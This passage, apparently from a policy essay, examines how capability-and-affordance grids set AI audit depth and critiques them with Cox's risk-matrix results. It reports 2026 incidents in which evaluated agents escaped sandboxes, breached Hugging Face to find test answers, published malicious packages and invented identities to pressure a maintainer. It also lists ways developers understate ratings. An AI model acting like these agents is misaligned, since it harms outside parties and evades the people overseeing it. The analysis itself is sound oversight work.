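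Benchmark scores can also overstate how well systems do ordinary work. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark is probably still the better guide for an audit of what a system could do at its worst, because an attacker can choose tasks that suit the system. A developer might nonetheless cite the internal figures to argue for a lower capability level.

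Measurement error adds to these difficulties. METR had only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours of human work, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The resulting confidence intervals often extended by a factor of two in both directions, so a system with a measured horizon of six hours might have a true horizon of three to twelve. METR also warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The error was therefore worst for the most capable systems, which are the most important to rate correctly.

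The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This suggests that a rater can be more confident about which of two models is ahead than about which side of a fixed boundary either falls on.

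*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a sense of the error in estimates for a current system. It measures how well Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, does when it answers without writing out its reasoning. The available tasks were mostly short, and Astra did almost perfectly on many of them, so they gave little indication of its limits. The analysts therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This cut the estimate from 150 minutes to about 19, with a confidence interval from eight minutes to one hour. If a grid had a boundary at 30 minutes, Astra could belong on either side of it. The original estimate of 150 minutes is well outside the interval, so the published error bars don't cover every reasonable choice of tasks.

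The position of a boundary also matters, and one at a time horizon of ten minutes would separate systems that hardly differ in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A small improvement in ability can therefore move a system's horizon from three minutes to 30, while moving it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement.

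### Rating affordances

A rater can read a system's affordances as the access its documents describe, the access it actually has, or the access it could obtain from there. The last corresponds to Sharkey and colleagues' reachable capabilities. In 2026, several groups of agents attacked outside systems during evaluations by their developers or testers, and these incidents show how much the three kinds of access can differ.

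Anthropic has described four incidents in which the documents were wrong, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

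Anthropic took some time to establish which tests had been connected to the internet. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had access, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A rater who relied on the test instructions would have chosen the lowest affordance level in good faith, and one who asked Anthropic in July for a list of connected tests would have received an incomplete answer.

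In the Hugging Face case, the documents described the original setup correctly, but the agents changed it. OpenAI (2026) explains that the test environment gave its models no direct internet access and let them install software packages only through an internal service. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face's live systems to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

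OpenAI had several chances to revise its view of the agents' access. OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed forbidden internet use in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or how much it mattered. OpenAI closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. An alert on 19 July led staff to uncover the activity. An inspector who checked the settings at the start of the tests would have found nothing wrong with them.

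To predict the breach, a rater would have had to ask what agents this skilled could do with access to the package service. A weaker model would have used the service only to install software, but these agents could also use it to get out. A rater who includes access a system could obtain therefore needs to know how capable the system is before choosing an affordance level.

When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its July test, it knew what access the agents had. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so agents could download tools for a hacking exercise, and had turned off the developers' misuse filters. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious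 code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent escaped from the test environment.

AISI hadn't expected the agents to use their internet access in this way. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as capabilities improved. One rater might describe the connection as "can download tools", which was its purpose, and another as "can contact anyone online". The second is the better basis for a rating because it covers everything the connection allows. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, so a rater can't use the incident to estimate how often agents with open access will misuse it.

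Outside raters have even less chance of finding out what access a system actually has. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The breach also didn't trigger California's requirement to report critical safety incidents, which covers a narrow set of harms and excludes a model's behaviour during an evaluation. A regulator relying on mandatory reports to correct an affordance rating would therefore not have received a report about this breach.

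### How far raters agree

*AgentStripes* provides some of the most detailed evidence on whether ratings of AI agents are repeatable. Three language models rated 30 public agents on 40 points, such as whether an agent needs approval for consequential actions. They scored each point from 0 to 3 based on the agents' code and documents, and fixed rules turned the scores into a level.

Naik and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. By convention, a value below 0.667 is too low to rely on. Alpha was 0.854 across all 40 points and 0.758 across the six that make up the safety requirement, but only 0.37 for whether an agent keeps untrusted input separate and 0.22 for whether it reveals its own failures. Both points belong to the safety requirement, so its overall alpha hid poor agreement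 on points that could decide a level.

The levels were repeatable only when the judges saw the same evidence. A new panel given the same files assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 agents. In another comparison, where the panel and most of the file selections had changed, the levels matched for 11 of 22 agents, no better than chance. The judges typically saw about 11 files out of more than 130. They sometimes declined to rate a point that could decide the level, and in every such case the material they needed existed but wasn't in their selection. Whoever chooses a rater's documents may therefore influence the level as much as the rater does.

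Human raters would probably agree less than these figures suggest. Nearly all the judges' answers came from one Claude model, and copies of a model are likely to interpret things similarly. *AgentStripes* also has written definitions for every score on its 40 points, whereas a grid might have only a sentence for each level. On the other hand, *AgentStripes* rates safeguards, and raters might agree more easily on a simple question of access, such as whether an agent can send email.

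Older research found that people differ widely in how they understand ordinary words for probability. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in 1964 that his colleagues had all approved a report calling an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked them what odds they had in mind, the answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Written definitions help, but people don't always apply them. In a 2009 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people read sentences from international climate reports, which define "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Many took it to mean something well below that, even with the definitions in front of them.

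AI risk assessments have the same difficulty with severity. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) describe a reviewer who must decide whether a system poses "high fairness risks", which means working out what counts as high, what evidence would show it, and how to weigh conflicting considerations. They propose replacing such judgements with 64 observable factors, such as how many people a failure would affect and how hard it would be to put right. A grid could similarly replace "moderate" access with a list of specific permissions.

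### When the developer proposes the rating

Developers will often propose their own ratings, because they know their systems best and outsiders may lack the access to check. Murphy and Matthews argue that teams building AI have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, since a higher rating may delay a launch or require more spending on controls. At the rough prices that Brundage and colleagues give, a developer that pays for its own audits would save at least $400,000 if its system were rated for an AAL-1 audit instead of an AAL-2 audit.

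A developer can lower a system's rating without lying. It can define the system as a single agent, put little effort into drawing out the system's abilities, report the access listed in the design documents, or ask for a rating shortly before connecting a new tool. A regulator would find it hard to penalise any of these, because honest raters make the same choices. Naik and colleagues also list more blatant methods, such as setting a step limit so high that it never takes effect, adding an approval stage that approves everything by default, or documenting safeguards that don't exist.

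Whether a team has reason to overstate or understate its agent's capability depends on how the rating is used. Under ExxonMobil's scheme, a higher capability rating lets an agent have more autonomy, so a team in a hurry would want to overstate what its agent can do. The same team would want to understate it in a grid that sets audit depth. A company that used both schemes could compare the two ratings and ask the team to explain any difference.

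Developers may also reach a favourable conclusion in good faith. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly said they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims. It had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and a developer with a few days to propose a rating before a launch would face similar pressure.

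### One coding agent, three audits

Suppose a payments company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its own software, and its regulator has adopted the following invented grid. The grid defines capability levels by the 50% time horizon on software tasks.

| | Low affordances: sealed workspace | Medium: can read outside the workspace; people approve all changes | High: can change live systems without approval |
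|---|---|---|---|
| High capability: over 8 hours | Standard | Deep | Deep |
| Medium capability: 1 to 8 hours | Light | Standard | Deep |
| Low capability: under 1 hour | Light | Light | Standard |

A light audit takes five auditor-days, enough to read the documents and repeat a few of the developer's tests. A standard audit takes 20 and adds the auditors' own tests and an inspection of the system's settings. A deep audit takes 60, and the auditors also try hard to draw out hidden abilities and find ways the system could get out of its workspace.

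The agent has a measured horizon of six hours, with a confidence interval from three to twelve. According to its design document, it works in a sealed workspace where it can install packages only through an internal service, and an engineer approves every change before it goes live. But someone turned on web browsing months ago to investigate a fault and forgot to turn it off. The package service also stores a password for the system that deploys new code.

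| Reading | Capability | Affordances | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As documented | Medium: the best estimate is 6 hours | Low: the design document describes a sealed workspace | Light, 5 days |
| As configured | Medium: the best estimate is 6 hours | Medium: the agent can read web pages, but an engineer approves its changes | Standard, 20 days |
| As it might become | High: the interval extends to 12 hours | High: the agent might obtain the stored password and bypass the engineer | Deep, 60 days |

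A rater could defend any of these three readings. The first uses the best estimate and the company's official records. The company would most likely propose this one. The second uses the same estimate but relies on a check of the settings. The third allows for error in the test and includes whatever a skilled agent could obtain, a possibility that seemed far-fetched to many people before the Hugging Face breach. The agent is the same in all three readings, but the deep audit takes twelve times as long as the light one.

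In this example, the disagreement about access matters more than the disagreement about capability. If the first rater raised only the capability level to high, the agent would get a standard audit, whereas raising only the affordance level to high would lead to a deep one. Access is also quicker to investigate. An engineer could probably find the forgotten browsing setting and the stored password in a day, and removing both would make the first reading much easier to defend. A new capability test would take longer, since METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and the result might still straddle the eight-hour boundary.

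## Checking whether the cells rank harms correctly

Even if raters put every system in the correct cell, a grid would misdirect auditors if systems in its low cells could do more harm than systems in its high ones. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox worked out when this happens in risk matrices. Some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so Cox's results apply directly to those matrices. A capability and affordance grid has different axes, and some of his results depend on what the axes measure.

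### Cox's rules for risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The test is demanding because a pair passes only if the ratings guarantee the right order wherever the two hazards lie within their cells. Pairs with the same rating fail, as do pairs that the matrix ranks correctly only by luck. The figure also depends on which pairs are likely to come up. The basic calculation defines risk as probability times severity, measures both from 0 to 1, and assumes that they are independent and evenly spread, as Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains.

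Cox then proposed three conditions that a sensible matrix should meet. By convention, red is the highest rating, green is the lowest, and yellow is anything in between.

- Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness requires any upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one to pass through a yellow cell on the way. Otherwise a slight rise in both probability and severity could take a risk straight from the bottom rating to the top.
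- Consistent colouring requires equal risks to have equal ratings, as far as a grid allows. No grid can manage this completely, because points of equal risk lie on a curve and cells have straight edges. Cox therefore enforces it only for red and green. A cell whose risks never get as high as any in a red cell should be green, for example, unless it lies between a green cell and a red one.

Weak consistency alone rules out many designs. It implies, for example, that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. I'll call this the neighbour rule.

 

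The proof uses the curve of points with the same risk as the midpoint of the shared edge. This curve slopes downwards, so it passes through both cells. Green points just above the curve have more risk than red points just below it, which contradicts weak consistency. For example, if a green cell meets a red one at severity 0.5, the green point with severity 0.49 and probability 0.59 has a risk of 0.29, while the red point with severity 0.51 and probability 0.41 has a risk of 0.21.

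The other consequence, the edge rule, is that no cell in the bottom row or left column can be red if the bottom-left cell is green. Every cell along those edges includes points where probability or severity, and therefore risk, is almost zero. A hazard with severity 0.9 and probability 0.01 has a risk of 0.009, a tenth of the risk of a hazard in the green bottom-left cell that scores 0.3 on both.

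Cox's theorem combines all three conditions. Every cell in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom may be red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours then has only one permitted colouring:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
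| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

With the axes cut into equal thirds, red covers one-ninth of this matrix and green covers five-ninths. A random pair of hazards therefore has a 2 × 1/9 × 5/9 chance, about 12%, of containing one red and one green. Only these pairs are certain to be ranked correctly by colour, because the range of risks in yellow overlaps with the ranges in red and green.

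Real matrices often break these rules. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel's *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* reviewed 30 papers from the oil and gas industry that recommended risk matrices as best practice, and every one broke at least one of Cox's rules.

### Testing the invented audit grid

The audit grid for the payments company's coding agent doesn't follow Cox's colouring either. It has three cells for each depth of audit, with the deep cells in the top right and the light cells in the bottom left. To test it, suppose capability and affordances each run from 0 to 1, the levels divide both scales into equal thirds, and harm is capability times affordances.

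The grid only just meets weak consistency, because the least harmful system that gets a deep audit and the most harmful one that gets a light audit both have a harm of 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.22. It breaks betweenness, because the light-audit cell for medium capability and low affordances touches the corner of the deep-audit cell for high capability and medium affordances. A single software release could push the coding agent's time horizon past eight hours and also let it read files outside its workspace. Its audit would then go from five days to 60, skipping the 20-day level.

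This jump would annoy the company, but it doesn't put any two systems in the wrong order. The grid also guarantees the order of more pairs than Cox's colouring does. With three deep cells and three light ones, a random pair has a 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 chance, about 22%, of containing one deep and one light. A designer who cares mainly about ranking could reasonably give up betweenness.

### Very different harms in the same cell

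Range compression is a more serious problem when harms vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a system's expected harm in dollars is 10^(4c + 3a), where c is capability and a is affordances, both from 0 to 1. Going from the bottom to the top of the capability scale multiplies harm by 10,000, and doing the same for affordances multiplies it by 1,000. With three equal levels on each axis, the cells cover these ranges:

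| | Low affordances | Medium affordances | High affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| High capability | $460 to $100,000 | $4,600 to $1 million | $46,000 to $10 million |
| Medium capability | $22 to $4,600 | $220 to $46,000 | $2,200 to $460,000 |
| Low capability | $1 to $220 | $10 to $2,200 | $100 to $22,000 |

Within each cell, capability can change the harm by a factor of 10^(4/3), about 22, and affordances can change it by a factor of 10. The most harmful system in a cell is therefore about 215 times as harmful as the least harmful one, yet both get the same audit. The ranges also overlap so much that a system with an expected harm of $20,000 could belong in any of five cells.

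Using five levels on each axis would cut the factor from 215 to 25, and using ten would cut it to 5. But with ten, the grid would have 100 cells, and its designer would have to justify the audit depth for each.

The formula is invented, but ranges this wide occur in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) placed 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions on a matrix adapted from Britain's National Health Service. Among the infections rated low, the calculated risks ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference.

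Categories without an upper limit can compress even more. In the drilling matrix that Thomas and colleagues examined, any loss above $20 million counts as catastrophic. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP, would get the same severity rating as one 2,500 times smaller. Similarly, Wolters Kluwer points out that an example table from the International Civil Aviation Organization has no category for an accident with one or two deaths, so a rater would have to group it with the loss of a whole aircraft. The top capability level in the invented audit grid starts at a time horizon of eight hours and has no upper limit. As systems improve, more of them will reach that level, and the grid will distinguish less between the systems that matter most.

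### Smaller harms with higher ratings

Even Cox's own colouring can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose again that harm is capability times affordances, with cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 on each axis. A system with capability 1.0 and affordances 0.66 has a harm of 0.66, but it is yellow because its affordances fall just short of the high level. A system that scores 0.67 on both axes is red because it just reaches the high level on each, although its harm is 0.45. The red system would get the deeper audit even though the yellow one is about one and a half times as harmful.

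Such cases are rare if the scores are independent and evenly spread. Under those assumptions, Cox's colouring puts about 56% of random pairs in the right order, gives the same rating to 43% and reverses only about 1%, so ties are a much bigger problem than reversals. The figure of less than 10% covers only the pairs that a matrix is guaranteed to rank correctly, and it can rank many more correctly than that.

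Real hazards aren't evenly spread, though, and open-ended categories make reversals easier. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the ten-pound leak gets the higher rating for its more severe spills. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. An AI system that makes a trivial mistake for each of a million users could be underrated in the same way.

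Reversals also occur when a disaster is unlikely. Thomas and colleagues show a drilling matrix in which a 5% chance of losing $250 million falls in a yellow cell. Its expected loss is $12.5 million, more than that of any red hazard in the example. Eight of the 30 papers they reviewed used matrices with this kind of structure.

### Rankings that depend on the scoring

To test the practice of multiplying category numbers, Thomas and colleagues ranked three possible outcomes of losing fluid while drilling a well. Most of the 30 papers they reviewed gave worse categories higher numbers, but five did the opposite, making 1 the worst. The table compares the rankings under each convention with expected losses calculated from the consequence values Thomas and colleagues used in a later test.

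| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20, ranked first | 2 × 3 = 6, ranked second |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15, ranked second | 4 × 2 = 8, ranked third |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12, ranked third | 5 × 1 = 5, ranked first |

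Reversing the numbers moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The more common convention also ranks the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses.

The position of the category boundaries can matter just as much. Thomas and colleagues redrew the probability categories so that each boundary was a fixed multiple of the one below it. With a multiple of 2.20, the blowout tied for first place, but with 2.25 it came last, and no engineer could say which multiple was correct.

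An audit grid with a verdict written in each cell avoids multiplying scores, but its designer still has to choose the verdicts. If the designer does this by adding or multiplying level numbers, the verdicts are just as arbitrary, and the arbitrariness is harder to see. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, describes a US Army matrix that weights consequence at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4 without explaining why. A regulator could just as easily weight capability above affordances without a good reason.

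Adding more axes doesn't solve this. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) compares two biological agents on three factors, each scored from 1 to 6. One agent scores 3, 3 and 6, and the other scores 4 on all three. If 3 and 4 both count as medium and 6 counts as high, the first agent looks more dangerous. Adding the scores gives a tie at 12. Multiplying them gives 54 for the first agent and 64 for the second, so the second looks more dangerous. The right answer depends on how the factors combine to cause harm, which the ratings don't show.

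### Which rules carry over to capability and affordances

Cox's proofs treat risk as probability times severity. Nobody has shown that harm equals capability times affordances, but the neighbour rule only requires harm to change continuously and to rise strictly with each axis.

Suppose a cell that assigns a light audit shares an edge with one that assigns a deep audit, and harm rises along that edge. Because harm is continuous, it barely changes across the edge. A system just inside the light cell near the top of the edge is therefore more harmful than a system just inside the deep cell near the bottom, even though it gets the lighter audit. A designer can therefore apply the neighbour rule without knowing how much harm any system causes.

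The assumption that harm rises with capability is more doubtful. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) reports defect rates for AI agents at three capability levels. In the baseline condition, the rates were 98% for weak agents, 50% for mid-level agents and 49% for strong ones. With the most engineered context (carefully prepared instructions and information), they fell to 52%, 0.5% and 0.8%. A defect isn't the same as harm, and these rates don't measure what a skilled agent could do for a criminal. But a weak agent with control of a company's payments may well cause more accidental harm than a strong one.

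If more capable systems cause fewer accidents but make deliberate misuse more dangerous, total harm could first fall and then rise as capability grows. A grid that only deepens audits as capability increases would then rank some systems incorrectly, however its cells were chosen. A regulator concerned mainly with catastrophic misuse can be more confident that harm rises with capability than one concerned with mistaken refunds.

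The neighbour rule also fails where harm jumps at a boundary. Harm might jump when an agent is allowed to change live systems without approval, because an engineer no longer catches its mistakes. If harm is again capability times affordances, the most harmful system in the cell for medium capability and medium affordances has a harm of 0.44, and the least harmful in the cell for medium capability and high affordances has 0.22. If removing the approval step more than doubled harm, every system in the high affordance cell would be more harmful than every system in the medium affordance cell. The designer could then assign deep audits to the high affordance cell and light audits to the medium one without misranking the systems in those two cells.

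Under the formula 10^(4c + 3a), the jump would have to multiply harm by about 22 to separate those cells, because capability alone changes harm that much within each of them. Boundaries based on permissions are the best candidates for real jumps. An eight-hour time horizon is unlikely to mark one, since an agent with a horizon of 8.1 hours can do almost exactly what it could at 7.9. But a permission boundary can be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to keep them off it, so for systems with their skills, the step between the two affordance levels was smaller than documented.

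The edge rule needs the stronger assumption that harm disappears when either axis is at zero. This holds for a model in cold storage. But a grid's lowest affordance level usually includes systems with some access, which a capable system may turn into much more. One example is an agent in a sealed workspace with a service for installing packages.

Under the formula 10^(4c + 3a), expected harm never falls to zero. The least harmful system with high capability and low affordances has an expected harm of $460, more than twice the maximum in the bottom-left cell. Giving the highly capable system a deep audit and the bottom-left cell a light one would therefore be consistent, even though the edge rule forbids it. Cox's colouring would now break weak consistency, because its green cell for high capability and low affordances would include harms of up to $100,000, while its red cell would start at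 $46,000. The invented audit grid would also break it, because its light audits would cover harms of up to $4,600 and its deep ones would start at $2,200.

A designer therefore shouldn't copy Cox's colouring into an AI audit grid. The bottom-left corner is the safest part to copy. For the rest of the left column, the designer has to decide how much harm a very capable system could do from a nearly closed environment, and the 2026 incidents are a good reason not to assume it could do none.

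Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, set the edges of their weather-warning matrix to the lowest level because there is always some small chance of severe weather, and a higher level would leave the public under a permanent warning. A permanent minimum level of auditing is less of a problem, and Brundage and colleagues recommend one for all frontier AI.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes to the opposite extreme. It rates a system on four axes, including capability, and assigns the highest tier that any one axis indicates. Applied to a capability and affordance grid, this rule would require deep audits for the whole top row and right column. That protects against a capable system escaping its restrictions, but it also means deeply auditing a capable model in cold storage and a very simple program with wide access. With few auditors available,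 those audits could take time away from systems that are high on both axes.

### Whether capable systems have more access or less

How often a grid misranks systems also depends on how the systems are spread across it. If more capable systems always have more affordances, a grid whose levels rise along both axes never reverses the order of two systems, though it still produces ties. If more capable systems usually have fewer affordances, reversals can become common.

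Cox's starkest example uses a matrix with two levels on each axis. In an audit grid version, harm is capability times affordances, and both scales are divided at 0.5. Systems below 0.5 on both axes are rated low, systems above it on one axis are rated medium, and systems above it on both are rated high. Every system in the example lies on the line a = 0.75 − c, where a is affordances and c is capability, so each gain in capability comes with an equal loss of affordances.

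| Capability | Affordances | Harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every system rated low is at least as harmful as every system rated medium, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and the low cell contains the systems whose two numbers are closest to equal. A coin toss would rank a low system and a medium one correctly half the time, whereas the grid almost always ranks them incorrectly. This is what Cox means when he calls matrices "worse than useless" for some negatively correlated risks.

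The result depends on the harm formula as well as the correlation. Under 10^(4c + 3a), harm rises steadily with capability along the same line. Medium systems with low capability are less harmful than every low system, and medium systems with high capability are more harmful. If systems are evenly spread along the line, the grid correctly ranks half of the pairs made up of one medium and one low system, which is no better than a coin flip.

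Evidence from real hazards is also less worrying than Cox's example. Vatanpour and colleagues chose blood infections because they expected the frequent ones to be mild and the severe ones rare, and the correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81. Yet every infection rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection rated low. They found reversals only after adding four artificial hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. A negative correlation makes reversals possible, but they occur only if the hazards also fall in particular positions on the grid.

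For AI systems, the correlation between capability and affordances could be positive or negative. Commercial pressure makes it positive, because a company gains more by giving tools and authority to a capable agent than to a less capable one. ExxonMobil's scheme also tends to make it positive, because it limits an agent's autonomy according to its capability. Theft and self-copying would have the same effect.

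Caution tends to have the opposite effect. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends using a model's cyber capability to decide which defenders and other users get access to it, so the models that are best at hacking could have some of the tightest restrictions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says limits on affordances and permissions should, other things being equal, reduce both the risk and the severity of harm from AI systems that escape human control. Vatanpour and colleagues make the more general point that managing risks tends to produce a negative correlation between severity and likelihood, because people work hardest to make the worst outcomes rare.

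An audit grid could strengthen this effect. If more access would move a capable agent into a 60-day audit, its developer has a reason to keep its access just below the boundary. That may make the agent safer, but it also puts more systems in the cells that are high on one axis and moderate on the other, which are the hardest to rank. The correlation between capability and access may therefore be positive at an ordinary company, which gives its best agents the most to do, and negative at a frontier developer, which restricts its most dangerous models.

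### What neither axis measures

Causes of harm that have no axis on the grid can also put systems in the wrong order, and even a small effect weakens the grid's guarantees. Under Cox's colouring, with harm as capability times affordances, red systems have a harm of at least 0.44 and green ones at most 0.33, a gap of a factor of 4/3. If something outside the grid can change harm by more than a third, a green system may be worse than a red one, and the grid no longer guarantees the order of any pair of systems.

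Propensity can easily have a larger effect than that. Suppose two models have the same capability and access, but one refuses 99% of harmful requests and the other 90%. The second complies with ten times as many. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that popular agent benchmarks, including tests of software repair and web navigation, don't in themselves measure resistance to attack or alignment over long tasks. A rater who uses them to set the capability level learns almost nothing about propensity. Some companies do consider propensity elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues quote passages from Google DeepMind's framework in which reaching a critical capability level prompts a further assessment, which can include the model's propensities and how far mitigations have reduced the risk.

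Safeguards and the rest of a system's setup also affect its accident rate. In the defect figures from *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, strong agents failed 58 times as often in the baseline condition as with the most engineered context. Mid-level agents with that context were far more reliable than strong agents without it. So two companies could run equally capable agents with equal permissions and have very different accident rates.

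The number of users is an affordance in Sharkey and colleagues' framework, but the invented grid defines its affordance levels only by what the coding agent can read and change. If 10,000 companies installed the same agent with the same permissions, it would stay in the same cell, even though one flaw could then cause 10,000 losses, possibly in the same week.

The severity of a failure also depends on which people and systems are exposed to it. An agent that can edit records without approval might inconvenience a cinema, but in a hospital it might kill a patient. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* bases its risk tiers on the likely consequences of failure, because a scheduling assistant and a clinical agent shouldn't need the same safeguards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* starts with the environment and the use, including whether a failure could spread through connected systems, and then covers affordances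 and permissions.

There is a case for leaving some of these factors out. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that the danger from a hacking tool depends on how easily people can adopt it, what resources attackers and defenders have, and how much damage an attack could do. It still recommends using capability as a stand-in for real-world risk, because modelling all these factors is difficult. Krisper notes that a missing factor is also hard to detect in numerical methods, so replacing a grid with a formula wouldn't by itself reveal the omission.

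Capability works best as a stand-in when the omitted factors are similar across the systems in the grid. A bank comparing ten agents that do similar work for the same staff could probably ignore the number of users and who is exposed, but a national regulator comparing a medical agent with a shopping assistant would have to account for both.

Another omission Wall identifies is how much the decision-maker minds each outcome. A sure loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million have the same expected harm, but a regulator might spend much more to prevent the second if losing $100 million would close a hospital. Measuring the AI system cannot determine this preference, so the regulator has to state it before anyone can judge whether the cells are in the right order.

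## Turning a risk level into auditor time

Even if a grid ranks every system correctly, assigning audit days by rank alone can waste auditors' time. Each day should go where it would avert the most harm, which depends on what auditors would find as well as how much harm is at stake. If the most dangerous system has flaws that auditors can hardly ever detect, an extra day might prevent more harm if spent on another system.

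Allocating a budget by the size of each risk can achieve much less than allocating it by risk reduction per unit of cost. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, simulated budgets allocated by size, using formulas such as probability times impact. The conditions favoured these formulas, because the components of risk were independent and evenly spread, and reducing one risk had no effect on the others. Even so, the formulas sometimes achieved only 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks.

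Small budgets are hard to allocate because some audits can't be divided. Suppose one audit takes 60 days and averts $12 million of harm, while two others take 30 days each and avert $5 million and $4 million. A regulator with 30 days should choose the audit that averts $5 million, but with 60 days it should replace that audit with the one that averts $12 million. A priority list can't produce both choices, because a larger budget only adds the next audit on the list.

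### The allocation formula

Most audits can be made longer or shorter, which makes the problem easier. Let V be the harm per year that an audit's findings could avert if auditors found everything, and let k be the rate at which they find problems. After e days, the audit averts:

Harm averted = V × (1 − exp(−k × e))

The term exp(−k × e) is the share that auditors haven't yet found, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero. If k is 0.03 per day, auditors find about 3% of whatever remains each day and have found half after 23 days. If k is 0.005, finding half takes 139 days. Each day of auditing averts less than the one before because less is left to find.

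A regulator with a fixed number of days wants to maximise the total across all its systems:

V₁ × (1 − exp(−k₁ × e₁)) + V₂ × (1 − exp(−k₂ × e₂)) + …

The marginal harm averted, meaning the harm that one more day of auditing a system would prevent, is approximately V × k × exp(−k × e). Suppose the last day on one system averts $50,000 of harm, and another day on a second system would avert $200,000. Moving a day from the first to the second averts an extra $150,000. The regulator can keep moving days until the marginal harm averted is the same for every system that gets any time. Because returns diminish on every system, no other split of the same days would avert more harm.

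If λ is this common value, then V × k × exp(−k × e) = λ, and solving for e gives the length of each audit:

e = ln(V × k ÷ λ) ÷ k

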